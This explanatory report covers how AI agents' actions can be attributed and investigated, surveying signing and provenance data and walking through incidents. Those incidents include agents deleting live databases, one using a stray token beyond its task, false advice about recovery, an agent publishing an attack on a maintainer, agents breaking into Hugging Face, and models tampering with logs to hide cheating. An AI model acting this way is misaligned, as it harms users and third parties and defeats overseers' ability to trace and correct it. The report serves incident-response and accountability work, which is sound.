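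Some of the 21 products may disclose that they are AI without documenting that they do so. Developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries, so the researchers had little help in finding such cases. Business platforms often leave disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent. The survey is also almost a year old and predates products such as Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026.

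### How many commits have a signature?

The largest count comes from *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026), which searched World of Code, an archive of public code. Of its 5.87 billion commits, 17.6% contained a signature, valid or not. Most authors with signed commits had not set up signing themselves, because GitHub automatically signs commits made on its website. Two platform keys account for 95.9% of all links between keys and authors.

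| Signatures on an author's commits | Share of 62.6 million authors |
|---|---|
| None | 49.0% |
| Only from a platform's or another shared key | 50.3% |
| At least one from a personal key | 0.74% |

The same data therefore supports both "half of all authors have a signed commit" and "fewer than 1% sign with their own key". The second figure is more useful for attribution. It is probably a little low, because Mockus has so far linked authors only to PGP keys, an older kind, and some developers use SSH keys.

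On the other hand, a key can have up to 50 author names and still count as personal. Of the 86,929 keys that had signed for exactly two names, 23,156 (27%) seemed to belong to two different people. An agent that committed under its own name with Alice's key would leave the same pattern.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates are much rarer. The archive has 224,639 signatures of the type that includes Gitsign's, or about one in every 26,000 commits.

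*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) reports a higher rate than World of Code's, from a much smaller sample. Of 869,437 commits, including those by bots and those made on GitHub's website, 33.3% had a correct signature. Fewer than 20% of the people who made commits had any verified ones. The sample comes from selected fields, such as security and web development, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

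Neither study gives a separate figure for AI agents. Their rate probably depends mostly on vendors' defaults, which differ between products.

### How many packages have build provenance?

Developers publish reusable software packages through registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares five such registries. PyPI (2025) published its own figures on attestations, its term for signed build records, in a review of the year. Two smaller counts cover only leading packages. *I audited the top 50 npm packages* is one developer's check from April 2026, and *PyPI now supports digital attestations* is a forum post from the feature's launch in November 2024.

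| Registry | Evidence | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Provenance on any release | Popular packages with regular releases | 51.4% |
| npm | Provenance on any release | Random packages with regular releases | 25.9% |
| npm | Provenance on the latest version | The 50 most downloaded packages | 12% (6 packages) |
| PyPI | Attestation on any release | Sampled packages with regular releases | 40% |
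| PyPI | Attestation | All uploads in 2025 | 17% |
| PyPI | Attestation | 360 top packages at launch | 6% (20 packages) |
| crates.io (Rust) | Record of the automated build that published it, on any release | Sampled packages with regular releases | 13% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | Sigstore signature | Releases of sampled packages | About 6% |
| Maven Central (Java) | Sigstore signature | Releases of sampled packages | About 0.1% |

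The two npm figures for leading packages, 51.4% and 12%, come from different counting methods. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, and counted a package if any of those releases had provenance. The audit checked only the latest version of each package and included old packages that rarely change. Its method is better suited to a company that wants to know how much of its installed software has provenance, although 50 packages is a small sample.

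The regular-release condition matters even more for ordinary packages. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, only 13.7% of the randomly chosen candidates met it, so the 25.9% figure is weak evidence about npm as a whole. Some packages also stop providing provenance. Of 188 npm and PyPI packages that had published a stable release with provenance, 19 later published one without it.

Maven Central has almost no Sigstore signatures, but it requires a PGP signature on every file, and 99% of the sampled packages had one. Requiring signatures can therefore get nearly all packages signed, though a PGP signature doesn't show which build produced the file. None of the rates in the table measures how often a package can be traced to an AI agent.

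### How many agents sign their web requests?

Arkose Labs, which sells defences against bots and fraud, examined logins, registrations, checkouts and similar actions on its customers' sites between July and September 2026. It found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions had no verified identity disclosure (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). The other 2.3% carried a verified Web Bot Auth signature (Hinton, 2026, *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are*).

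This definition of disclosure is narrow, so an agent that truthfully gave its name but didn't sign its requests could fall within the 97.7%. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) describes the missing information as what the agent was or whom it represented, but a Web Bot Auth signature wouldn't identify the person behind the agent.

Arkose also decided for itself which sessions came from agents and which were legitimate, based on their behaviour and browser. It counted only named agent products as agents and treated all other automation as bots. It published percentages but not the number of sessions, which makes the result hard to check.

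The overall signing rate depends heavily on which products are used most. ChatGPT agent signed 78.4% of its sessions and was the only agent to sign on a large scale. If nearly all its sessions were legitimate, it could have produced only about 3% of all legitimate sessions (2.3 divided by 0.784). Muse, which looks like a Chrome browser to websites, grew more than 30-fold in September. Growth like this could lower the signed share even if ChatGPT agent kept signing at the same rate.

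Still, the main finding is plausible, because the AI Agent Index, which has no product to sell, also found that only ChatGPT agent signed its requests.

### What companies report about their own agents

Most of the surveys of organisations come from companies with something to sell. Stevenson's *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident* presents Arkose Labs' (2026) survey of 300 business leaders, which it published with Tech Studio. Postman, which sells tools for building APIs, ran a much larger survey, which Control Institute summarises in *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, combined several vendor-sponsored surveys in a research note that Stojan describes.

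| Survey | Respondents | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkose, February 2026 | 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI, from three world regions | "Very confident" that they could definitively prove an agent caused an incident | 26% |
| Postman, reported in November 2026 | Nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives | Let agents use the same credentials as other API clients | About 30% |
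| Postman, reported in November 2026 | The same | Haven't worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents | About 40% |
| Cloud Security Alliance note, June 2026 | Several surveys with different methods | Use shared service accounts for agents | 43% |
| Cloud Security Alliance note, June 2026 | The same | Let agents operate under a person's identity | 31% |
| Cloud Security Alliance note, June 2026 | The same | Cannot reliably tell agent activity from human activity in logs | 68% |

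Arkose's 26% figure measures confidence rather than ability, since nobody asked the 300 leaders to trace an actual incident. The other 74% may include many who were fairly confident. The stated margin of error of 5.6 percentage points would be meaningful only for a random sample.

An earlier Arkose Labs survey, from November 2025, shows how much the results depend on the question asked. Arkose Labs reported that 98% of companies felt confident that they could distinguish people from AI agents. Both this result and the later one can be true, because telling agents from people is a different task from proving what caused an incident, and "confident" is a lower bar than "very confident". But Arkose Labs presented the high figure as overconfidence and the low one, in its later report, as an "attribution crisis", and both interpretations help to sell its products.

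Postman's questions are more useful because they concern what companies do. But only a quarter of the organisations surveyed had agents calling their APIs in production. If the 30% is a share of that quarter, as the wording suggests, it represents about 8% of all the organisations.

The Cloud Security Alliance labels its note as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed, so it warrants more caution. A company can also use both shared accounts and people's identities, so the 43% and the 31% can't be added together. Together, the surveys support the claim that agents often use credentials that don't identify them, but they don't give a reliable figure for how often.

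### Does anyone check the evidence?

PyPI checks every attestation when a developer uploads it and rejects any it can't verify. PyPI (2024) explains that it had found many older PGP signatures on the site that neither it nor users could verify. Even with this check, someone who installs a package still has to decide whether the right project built it.

The best evidence on users concerns pnpm, a program that installs packages from npm. Since November 2025, it has offered an optional setting that blocks a release if its publication evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on. This is a minimum because the search couldn't include private projects. The study doesn't give the total number of projects that use pnpm. The setting checks only what kind of evidence a release has, so a release with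 provenance from an attacker's own project could pass.

With the setting on, even this simple check stopped pnpm from installing the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. A single release caused 14 of the 16 failures among the most downloaded packages. A maintainer of semver, a very widely used package, had published a security fix for an older version by hand, without provenance. More than a third of the repositories that had turned the setting on had also exempted some releases from it.

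The benefit is less certain. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and together included 41 malicious releases. The setting would have flagged 17 of these releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence. Refusing to install any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 without using provenance. A team could reasonably decide that checking provenance before every installation isn't yet worth the trouble.

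A stricter check would compare the full identity in each signing certificate with the previous one. In the study, this raised an alert for 125 of 165 packages with at least two such signatures, largely because the certificate includes the name of a Git branch or release tag, which often changes. Ignoring that name reduced the number of flagged packages to 23.

Provenance can still be useful after an attack. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders used attestations to audit the 2024 attack on the Python package Ultralytics. Two of the malicious releases had come through the project's own automated workflow, and two others through an unrevoked upload token. Investigators needed to tell these apart because each route required a different fix.

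The evidence about websites is indirect. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome, another seller of bot protection, sent ten kinds of automated test visitor to 21,491 sites, and 65.3% let all ten through. The test didn't measure whether sites verify signatures, but a site that lets all ten through is unlikely to be checking agents' identities carefully.

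Without such a check, an agent's name is easy to misuse. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits under a popular agent's name in one October week. All were failed attempts to log in with stolen passwords. Cequence, the security company that supplied the data, counted fewer genuine agent visits than that across five industries in the same week.

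### Why is use so low?

The evidence is strongest for **defaults**. In trusted publishing, an automated build uploads a package under its own identity. According to Sigstore, projects that publish this way with the standard GitHub workflow produce PyPI attestations automatically. In 2025, just over 20% of PyPI's file uploads came through trusted publishing, and 17% of uploads had an attestation. If both figures count uploads in the same way, as many as 85% of the uploads through trusted publishing had one. The pattern is the same in commit signing, where far more authors have a signature added automatically by a platform than one made with their own key.

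The burden of adopting these schemes is mostly time and inconvenience. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* explains that trusted publishing on npm accepted only two build providers and could require teams to rewrite their release process. Each package could also have only one trusted publishing configuration, so some maintainers kept a long-lived token for their other releases, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). GitHub announced the end of this limit there in September.

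Adopting provenance can also oblige maintainers to keep using it. In April 2026, the maintainers of the uuid package published a security fix for an older version by hand. Because a newer version had come through trusted publishing, pnpm blocked the fix for anyone using the optional setting, and the maintainers had to release it again five days later. If uuid had never used trusted publishing or provenance, pnpm would have accepted the first release.

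The lack of a verifier discourages both agent vendors and websites from using these schemes. A vendor gains little by signing its agent's requests if websites ignore the signatures, and a website that required signatures between July and September would have turned away nearly all the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate.

**Penalties for disclosing AI use** are plausible, but the evidence is mostly individual cases. Arkose's chief executive told Hinton that uncertainty about who bears the losses was making many companies less willing to let agents log in. An agent that looks like an ordinary browser avoids this problem, and Staufer and colleagues note that the product Browser Use advertises its ability to get past anti-bot systems. Kernel developers who feared a backlash had a similar reason to leave out AI labels.

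Hiding an agent's identity can also be risky. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet agent did not identify itself. But sites don't always ban the hidden agents they discover. A telecoms company in Pogorelec's article noticed a personal agent posing as a desktop browser on its site and let it continue under monitoring. To measure how much more often agents are refused when they identify themselves, researchers would have to send the same agent to the same websites with and without a signature.

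### What the published figures leave out

None of these studies gives the share of agents' commits signed with the agent's own key. The pnpm count comes closest to measuring the share of package installations in which someone checks who built the software. Arkose's figures show how many agents sign their web requests, but not how many websites would detect a missing or false signature.

The largest gap in the data is how many log entries identify both the agent and the person it acted for. The surveys cover whether companies give agents shared or personal credentials, but not what the resulting logs record. Cloud companies could count the entries that identify both, but they couldn't easily find agents that were using a person's ordinary account.

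A practical test would also be better than another survey of how confident companies are that they can trace an agent's actions. A company could have an agent make a harmless change, ask an employee who wasn't involved to identify the session and who requested the change, and record how long it took and whether the answer was right.

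## What does an incident responder need to know?

On Wednesday morning, Alice's colleague knew only that a storage bucket was missing and that the company needed its invoices back. A responder has to notice that something is wrong, find out what else the same actor changed, stop that actor, repair the damage and explain what happened.

Security teams already respond to password thefts and viruses, but they need different evidence and different ways to intervene when an agent is involved. Akto's *What does an AI security incident response plan look like?* (2026), a security vendor's guide, advises responders to revoke tool permissions and end sessions instead of disconnecting a machine, and to collect prompts, source documents and saved memory instead of disk images.

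| Stage | What the colleague must find out | Record or control needed | How soon | Cost of not having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Did something delete data it should have kept? | An alert that includes the account and session | Minutes | The agent keeps working, and the loss surfaces only when someone needs the data |
| Scope | What else did this session change, and which other sessions had the same configuration? | Logs that people can search by session identifier and configuration hash | Hours | Someone has to check everything done with Alice's key |
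| Contain | How can the company stop this session alone? | A credential that belongs to the session and that an administrator can revoke | Minutes | Cancelling the shared key also stops Alice and the billing session |
| Repair | What was in the bucket, and can anyone restore it? | The exact call, a list of backups and the deadline for undoing the deletion | Before that deadline | The company gives up on data it could have recovered |
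| Explain | Why did the agent delete the bucket? | The agent's input, instructions, permissions and approvals at that moment | Days or weeks, from material saved at the time | The company fixes the wrong thing |

The first stage can take from minutes to months. Goli describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which monitoring detected unusual outgoing data, and the team contained the agent within an hour. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, received no notice until September 10, 84 days later.

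### Stopping one session without stopping everyone

The colleague needs to run two searches to find the scope of the incident. A search for the tidying session's identifier should return all nine of its deletions. A search for its configuration hash should return sessions on other laptops that loaded the same instructions and might soon make the same mistake. Akto adds that responders should consider every system the agent could reach, not only the one where somebody noticed the problem. For Alice's agent, that means every system her cloud key gives access to.

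If the tidying session has its own credential, an administrator can quickly contain it by revoking that credential, and Alice and the billing session can keep working. If all the company's agents share a service account, revoking one session may leave the others with the same access, according to NHI Mgmt Group, an industry body. Cancelling the whole account could cut off too much. Zenity's *AI Incident Response* warns that isolating the wrong thing can take down every legitimate use of the same system.

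Ending an agent's session may not stop actions it has already queued, such as a deletion scheduled for that night, so Goli recommends cancelling those too. Dodds (2026), in *An AI agent audit log for production access*, gives the example of an agent that voids a batch of invoices over a weekend. The cause could be a scheduled job that someone turned on months earlier, so Dodds recommends logging who switched each automation on or off, and why. Dodds's company sells such a log, but the recommendation applies to any product.

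Someone must also have the authority to stop the agent. Reco, another security vendor, says unclear ownership causes more delay in practice than the technical differences between agents and laptops. The owner may be whoever clicked "Allow" on a consent screen, and that person may be on vacation when the incident happens.

Responders should save the agent's memory and transcript before they delete anything, but they shouldn't let a destructive run continue in order to do so. When OpenAI found that its agents had taken over an internal service in July 2026, it took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials on the same day.

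### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. Replit is a company that hosts and runs code. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything.

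Lemkin was using the agent at the time, so nobody had to work out which agent was responsible, but repairing the damage was difficult. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but that Lemkin then recovered the data manually. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A responder should therefore get the list of backups from the hosting company, not from the agent.

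Repairing the damage can also destroy evidence. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, says that a rollback reverts the AI conversation context along with the code and database. Anyone who restores the database before exporting the conversation could lose the best record of what the agent had read.

Replit has since separated development databases from live ones, and it says its agent cannot modify the live database. However, when someone publishes an application, any changes the agent made to the development database's structure, including deleted tables, are also made to the live database. An agent's mistake could therefore still reach live data, and the most recent action before the damage would be a person clicking "publish".

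### The matplotlib maintainer, February 2026

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After he rejected a code change from the agent MJ Rathbun, it published a long blog post attacking him. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up their own agents.

It was obvious which account the agent used, but not who operated it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that the technology allowed harassment with "zero traceability" to the person behind it. When he wrote this, the agent was still active on GitHub and nobody had claimed it.

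The operator came forward anonymously after six days. In a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so any one provider's logs would have shown only part of what the agent did.

Shambaugh had the agent's public activity on GitHub, its blog posts and whatever the operator chose to share. He could not revoke the agent's credentials, so he asked the operator to shut the agent down. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a record. This was useful because deleting the account would have removed most of the independent evidence.

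### PocketOS, April 2026

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in nine seconds on April 24. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

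No responder can contain a nine-second deletion. A company has to prevent it with a narrower token or make it reversible.

Crane could name the agent and the model immediately because PocketOS had been running them. Railway had much less information. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company's system treated the request exactly as it would a command from a developer or an automated build.

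More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway eventually recovered the data. It keeps separate backups for disasters, but the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. An accurate list of backups, stored apart from the volume, could have prevented much of the reconstruction work.

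Crane and Railway disagree about how narrowly Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane writes that they could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says that tokens for a single workspace or project existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. They agree that this token could delete the live volume, although Crane had created it to manage web addresses.

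Railway has since extended its 48-hour undo period to deletions made through its API. Responders previously had to act within seconds, but they now have two days to undo such a deletion if someone notices it in that time.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

In this case, the victim and the operator were different companies, and for several days neither knew that they were investigating the same event. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a later technical report by OpenAI.

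| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An OpenAI alert leads responders to a cybersecurity evaluation; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal package service, and takes it offline |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it |
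| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate the evaluation |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same model family |

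Nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings and connected their investigations through three matches. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the hostname of OpenAI's package service and an account on a third company's site that the agents had used for storage. None of these was an agent identifier.

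Hugging Face had good records of the actions themselves. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of the usual days. The safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish a responder from an attacker and blocked the attack data, so the company ran an open model on its own machines. A company that plans to use AI for this work should test before an incident whether its chosen model will process attack data.

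OpenAI had more information about the agents but had made them hard to tell apart by giving many research workloads the same credential for the package service. Goli cites an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Responders also need to search by configuration, as the July 29 entry shows. OpenAI took nine days after linking its agents to the attack to find the last running version of the model family.

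### The same questions for each incident

| Question | Replit | matplotlib | PocketOS | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | Replit's own | An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun | Cursor | About 700 agents in OpenAI's tests |
| Whose authority? | Lemkin's project | The agent's own accounts, set up by its operator | A PocketOS token with access to the whole account | Exposed credentials of Hugging Face users, then internal ones |
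| What configuration? | Direct access to live data | Several models and an editable personality file | Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor's rules and the project's rules | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards |
| What records? | The user's session | Public activity and the operator's account | The deletion request and the agent's own explanation | Event logs at both companies, and files from an outside account |
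| How long to find out? | Immediately | Agent immediately; operator after six days | Immediately | Nine days from the start of the intrusion |
| What stayed unknown? | Why the agent gave false advice about recovery | The operator's name, and who wrote parts of the personality file | Why the agent chose to delete | How much each cause contributed |

At Replit and PocketOS, the quick answers came from customers who had been using the agents. If either agent had run overnight on a schedule, the responder would have started from the access log, as Alice's colleague did.

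### How long does the evidence last?

A provider may delete its copy of the evidence before an investigation ends. OpenAI's default 30-day retention period for API data, which Darinor cites, would have run out 54 days before Services Australia received its notice. Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider keeps no copy, so the customer has to save everything itself from the first day.

Products that sit between agents and other services also keep records for a limited time. Dodds's product, Kody, keeps records of runs for about 30 days, and its view of recent runs covers only the last seven days. At Replit, a rollback could end the conversation record at any time.

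Even within the retention period, a service's log may show only which key was used. Dodds points out that the agent vendor's transcript can supply some of the missing information for one engineer, but not across a team or for scheduled work.

The company should therefore keep its own copies of the model's inputs, the documents and memory the agent retrieved, its configuration, and any approvals. Keeping them for at least four months would cover a delay like the Australian one and leave about a month to investigate. Goli reasonably suggests keeping less for low-risk agents, such as one that summarises public documents.

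Darinor recommends giving the agent's software a credential that can add entries to this archive but not read, change or delete them. Investigators would use a different credential. Each entry should also include the version of the record format it follows, or the company may struggle to interpret it months later. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data, has settled field names for calls to models, but according to Darinor its fields for sessions, agent identity and handovers between agents are still experimental. If a company relies on those names, a search written for one version could miss records from the next.

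### Identifying the agent doesn't explain the failure

On June 27, OpenAI's responders correctly traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but they did not recognise how serious the activity was and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The PocketOS incident has at least three plausible causes, each with a different remedy. The agent deleted something without permission, PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, and Railway deleted volumes immediately. Crane emphasises the failings of Cursor and Railway, while Abdelwahab emphasises the token and the agent. Both have commercial reasons to do so, but both descriptions can be accurate.

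The agent's "confession" provides less information than Crane suggests. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken every principle it was given. As with any reasoning a model states, this may not be the real cause of its choice. The safety rule it quoted prohibited destructive *git* commands, but the agent had deleted the volume with a web request to Railway. A saved copy of the full instructions would show whether another rule covered that request.

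Shambaugh's analysis is a better model because it compares several explanations and gives odds for each:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without direction | 75% | 59 hours of continuous activity; long posts in quick succession |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout and remained anonymous |
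| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | People have posed as agents elsewhere |

Even within the first explanation, the cause is unclear. The agent's personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but the agent could edit the file itself. The operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. The remedy is to write better instructions if the operator wrote those lines, or to stop agents from rewriting their own instructions if the agent added them. A dated copy of the file from each session, with a record of who made each edit, could have settled this.

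Zenity advises responders to establish early whether someone manipulated the agent or the agent followed legitimate instructions that led to harm. For the invoices, that means reading everything that entered the model's input before 14:32. Hidden text on a web page would suggest an attacker. If there were none, responders would look next at the employer's instructions and Alice's vague request.

### Finding the faulty step when several agents worked together

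When CodeHelper passes the job to BucketScout, the responder also has to decide which of them went wrong and where. Researchers call this failure attribution. It starts from a complete log of what each agent did, so it differs from finding out which agent used an account.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, the first public benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes its 184 logs of failed tasks, of which 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled and 58 from Magentic-One, a team that people designed. Human experts discussed each log until they agreed on the agent and step. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model identify them: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, and repeatedly narrowing the search to half of the log.

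Models find the right agent much more often than the right step. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), direct screening by a language model had these results:

| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| 58 from the team people designed | 53% | 19% |
| 126 from algorithm-built teams | 42% | 29% |

The paper's full method, EMFA, models how an error spreads from one step to later ones. In October 2026, it identified the faulty step more accurately than any other method compared on both sets of logs, including the previous leader, CHIEF. It was still more reliable at identifying the faulty agent than the faulty step. Long logs are particularly difficult because many steps may separate the error from the visible failure.

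Part of the problem is deciding what "responsible" means. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) gives an exact definition, in which the failure step is the earliest point after which nothing could have saved the task:

`t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation after step t fails`

In the four-record version of Alice's case, she approved deletions at 14:04, CodeHelper passed on the permission at 14:30 and BucketScout deleted the bucket at 14:32. BucketScout could still have stopped and asked before deleting it, so under the definition the deletion is the failure step and BucketScout is responsible. If the storage service had offered a 48-hour undo, the deletion would not have made the loss inevitable, and the failure step would have come later, possibly when no agent was running. The definition is good for finding the last chance to prevent a failure, but a responder who relies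 on it can overlook a bad decision that made the failure likely. Nobody can observe every feasible continuation, so in practice an expert or a model has to estimate the failure step.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models have done badly on Who&When largely because the benchmark accepts only one cause per failure. The paper proposes a benchmark that allows several, and recommends collecting explanations from different models and repeated attempts. Accepting several causes suits Alice's case, where a reader could reasonably blame the request, the broad approval or BucketScout. But a test that accepts several answers is easier to pass by luck, so higher scores on it would not by themselves mean better diagnosis.

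Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, avoids arguments over what caused each failure because its developers introduced the cause themselves. They inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. *ReCast* (2026) describes the resulting 12,326 failed runs, which cover 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error. Real incidents, however, may involve several smaller mistakes that no single inserted error resembles.

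Some tests also supply the correct answer to the original task, which makes it easier to see where a team went wrong. *BLADE* (2026) withholds this answer and removes any data that would reveal where its developers inserted an error. These conditions are closer to a responder's, although Alice's colleague would know that the invoices should still exist.

A responder can use these methods to choose which parts of a long log to read first, but their step accuracy is too low for deciding which agent's permissions to remove, let alone which vendor to blame.

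### Why a rerun may not repeat the event

Small variations in a model's calculations can make the agent act differently in a rerun, and an incident also changes what the agent was reacting to. The invoice bucket no longer exists, CodeHelper may have saved new notes to its memory, and a web page it read on Tuesday may be different by Friday. At OpenAI, agents were also responding to messages from hundreds of other agents, so a faithful rerun would need all those messages in the same order.

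The model itself may be unavailable. OpenAI withdrew the main model from use five days after linking it to the Hugging Face intrusion. This was a sensible way to contain it, but any later rerun would have required OpenAI to switch the model back on.

A single rerun is therefore poor evidence, but many reruns can show whether a particular factor matters. After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often its models compromised infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. Alice's employer could similarly run the tidying task in a copy of its cloud account, 100 times with Monday's instructions and 100 times with Tuesday's. If the agent deleted the invoices in 3 of the first 100 runs and 40 of the second 100, the edit to the instructions would be a likely cause, even though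 no run exactly matched the original.

Responders can also use a saved record to answer questions that don't require the agent to act again. OpenAI ran its automatic review system on records from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Alice's employer could test a new alert on Tuesday's log in the same way.

### A minimum record

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to log the account, role, authentication method, device, and session or correlation identifiers. Those fields help a responder scope an incident, but the responder also needs to know whom to call, what to revoke, and how long the damage remains reversible. The record below adds those items to the configuration and input records the company needs to explain what happened.

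| Field | For the invoice deletion | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Session, and the session that started it | `tidying-2e9f`, none | Scope |
| Requester, and an owner who can stop the agent | Alice; the cloud team's on-call number | Contain |
| How the session began | Typed request, not a schedule | Scope |
| Credential identifier, permissions and expiry, but never the secret itself | Session token 58, list and delete buckets, 14:40 | Contain |
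| Configuration hash, with a saved copy and the author of the last edit | `90d1...`, edited by the employer on Tuesday | Scope, explain |
| Action, exact target, time, result and the service's request number | Delete bucket `invoices`, 14:32, succeeded, request 7714 | Scope, repair |
| How to undo it, and the deadline | Restore from backup, 30 days | Repair |
| Hash and address of the model's full input | `5be8...`, in the company's archive | Explain |
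| Approval or rule that allowed the action | Alice's approval at 14:04, no limit on which buckets | Explain |

The service's request number matters because it links the company's record to the service's independent one. The undo field should be filled in by the storage service or a backup system rather than the agent, because Replit's agent gave a wrong answer about recovery.

| Incident | Fields that would have helped most | What the record would not have solved |
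|---|---|---|
| Replit | Undo method; a saved input outside the project | The agent's reason for giving false advice |
| matplotlib | Owner; dated configuration with the author of each edit | An anonymous operator could refuse to share the record, or invent one |
| PocketOS | Credential permissions; undo method and deadline | Railway's log would still have lacked the agent's name |
| Hugging Face | Session; a separate credential for each workload; configuration | Agents could have altered records within their reach |

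If the agent can edit the archive, it may have altered the records the responder is reading. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating in evaluations.

Separate credentials for each workload would have made it easier to work out which runs were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion and shut down only those. They wouldn't have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on July 5 and 6, and the agents found another way out within days.

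A small company that can't build all of this at once should probably start with a separate credential for each session and an undo period for deletions. Both limit the damage even if nobody finds out why the agent acted. The company should save the model's inputs next, because it can add an owner's name or a backup list after an incident but can't recover an input it never kept.

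## Who answers for the change, and who may learn their name?

If Alice's company had kept the full minimum record, her colleague could have shown by Wednesday afternoon that the tidying session deleted the invoices, that Alice had started it, and that her employer had edited its instructions that morning. Everyone involved might accept this account and still disagree about who should bear the loss.

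Who answers for a change depends on what each party had promised and what it could reasonably have prevented, and an agent's log contains little about either. For example, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses from their AI agents. If another bank's contract covered such losses, that bank would pay, even if the log were identical.

People can also settle responsibility without a complete trace. A customer who lost money because the invoices disappeared could bring a claim against Alice's employer without knowing which session deleted them, or even that an agent was involved. The employer would need those details to decide what to fix and whether to seek money from the provider.

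### Evidence that could shift the blame

| Who might answer | Evidence against them | Evidence in their favour |
|---|---|---|
| Requester (Alice) | She left her cloud key in a file although company rules prohibited it | Nobody had told her that the agent could read the file |
| Operator (her employer) | It removed the instruction to ask before deleting storage | The provider's documentation promised that the agent would always ask |
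| Provider (CodeHelper's maker) | The agent ignored a clear instruction, and other customers had reported the same fault | The employer had switched off a confirmation step |
| Approver (the administrator who set the key's permissions or, for the billing fix, Ben) | The administrator allowed deletions that Alice's job didn't require, or Ben approved code he hadn't read | The code changed after Ben's review |

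More than one party could be at fault. Much of the evidence of fault would also come from outside the agent's logs, such as company rules, training records and other customers' complaints. If the company had saved every model input but not the security policy in force on Tuesday, it could show what the agent did but not whether Alice had broken a rule.

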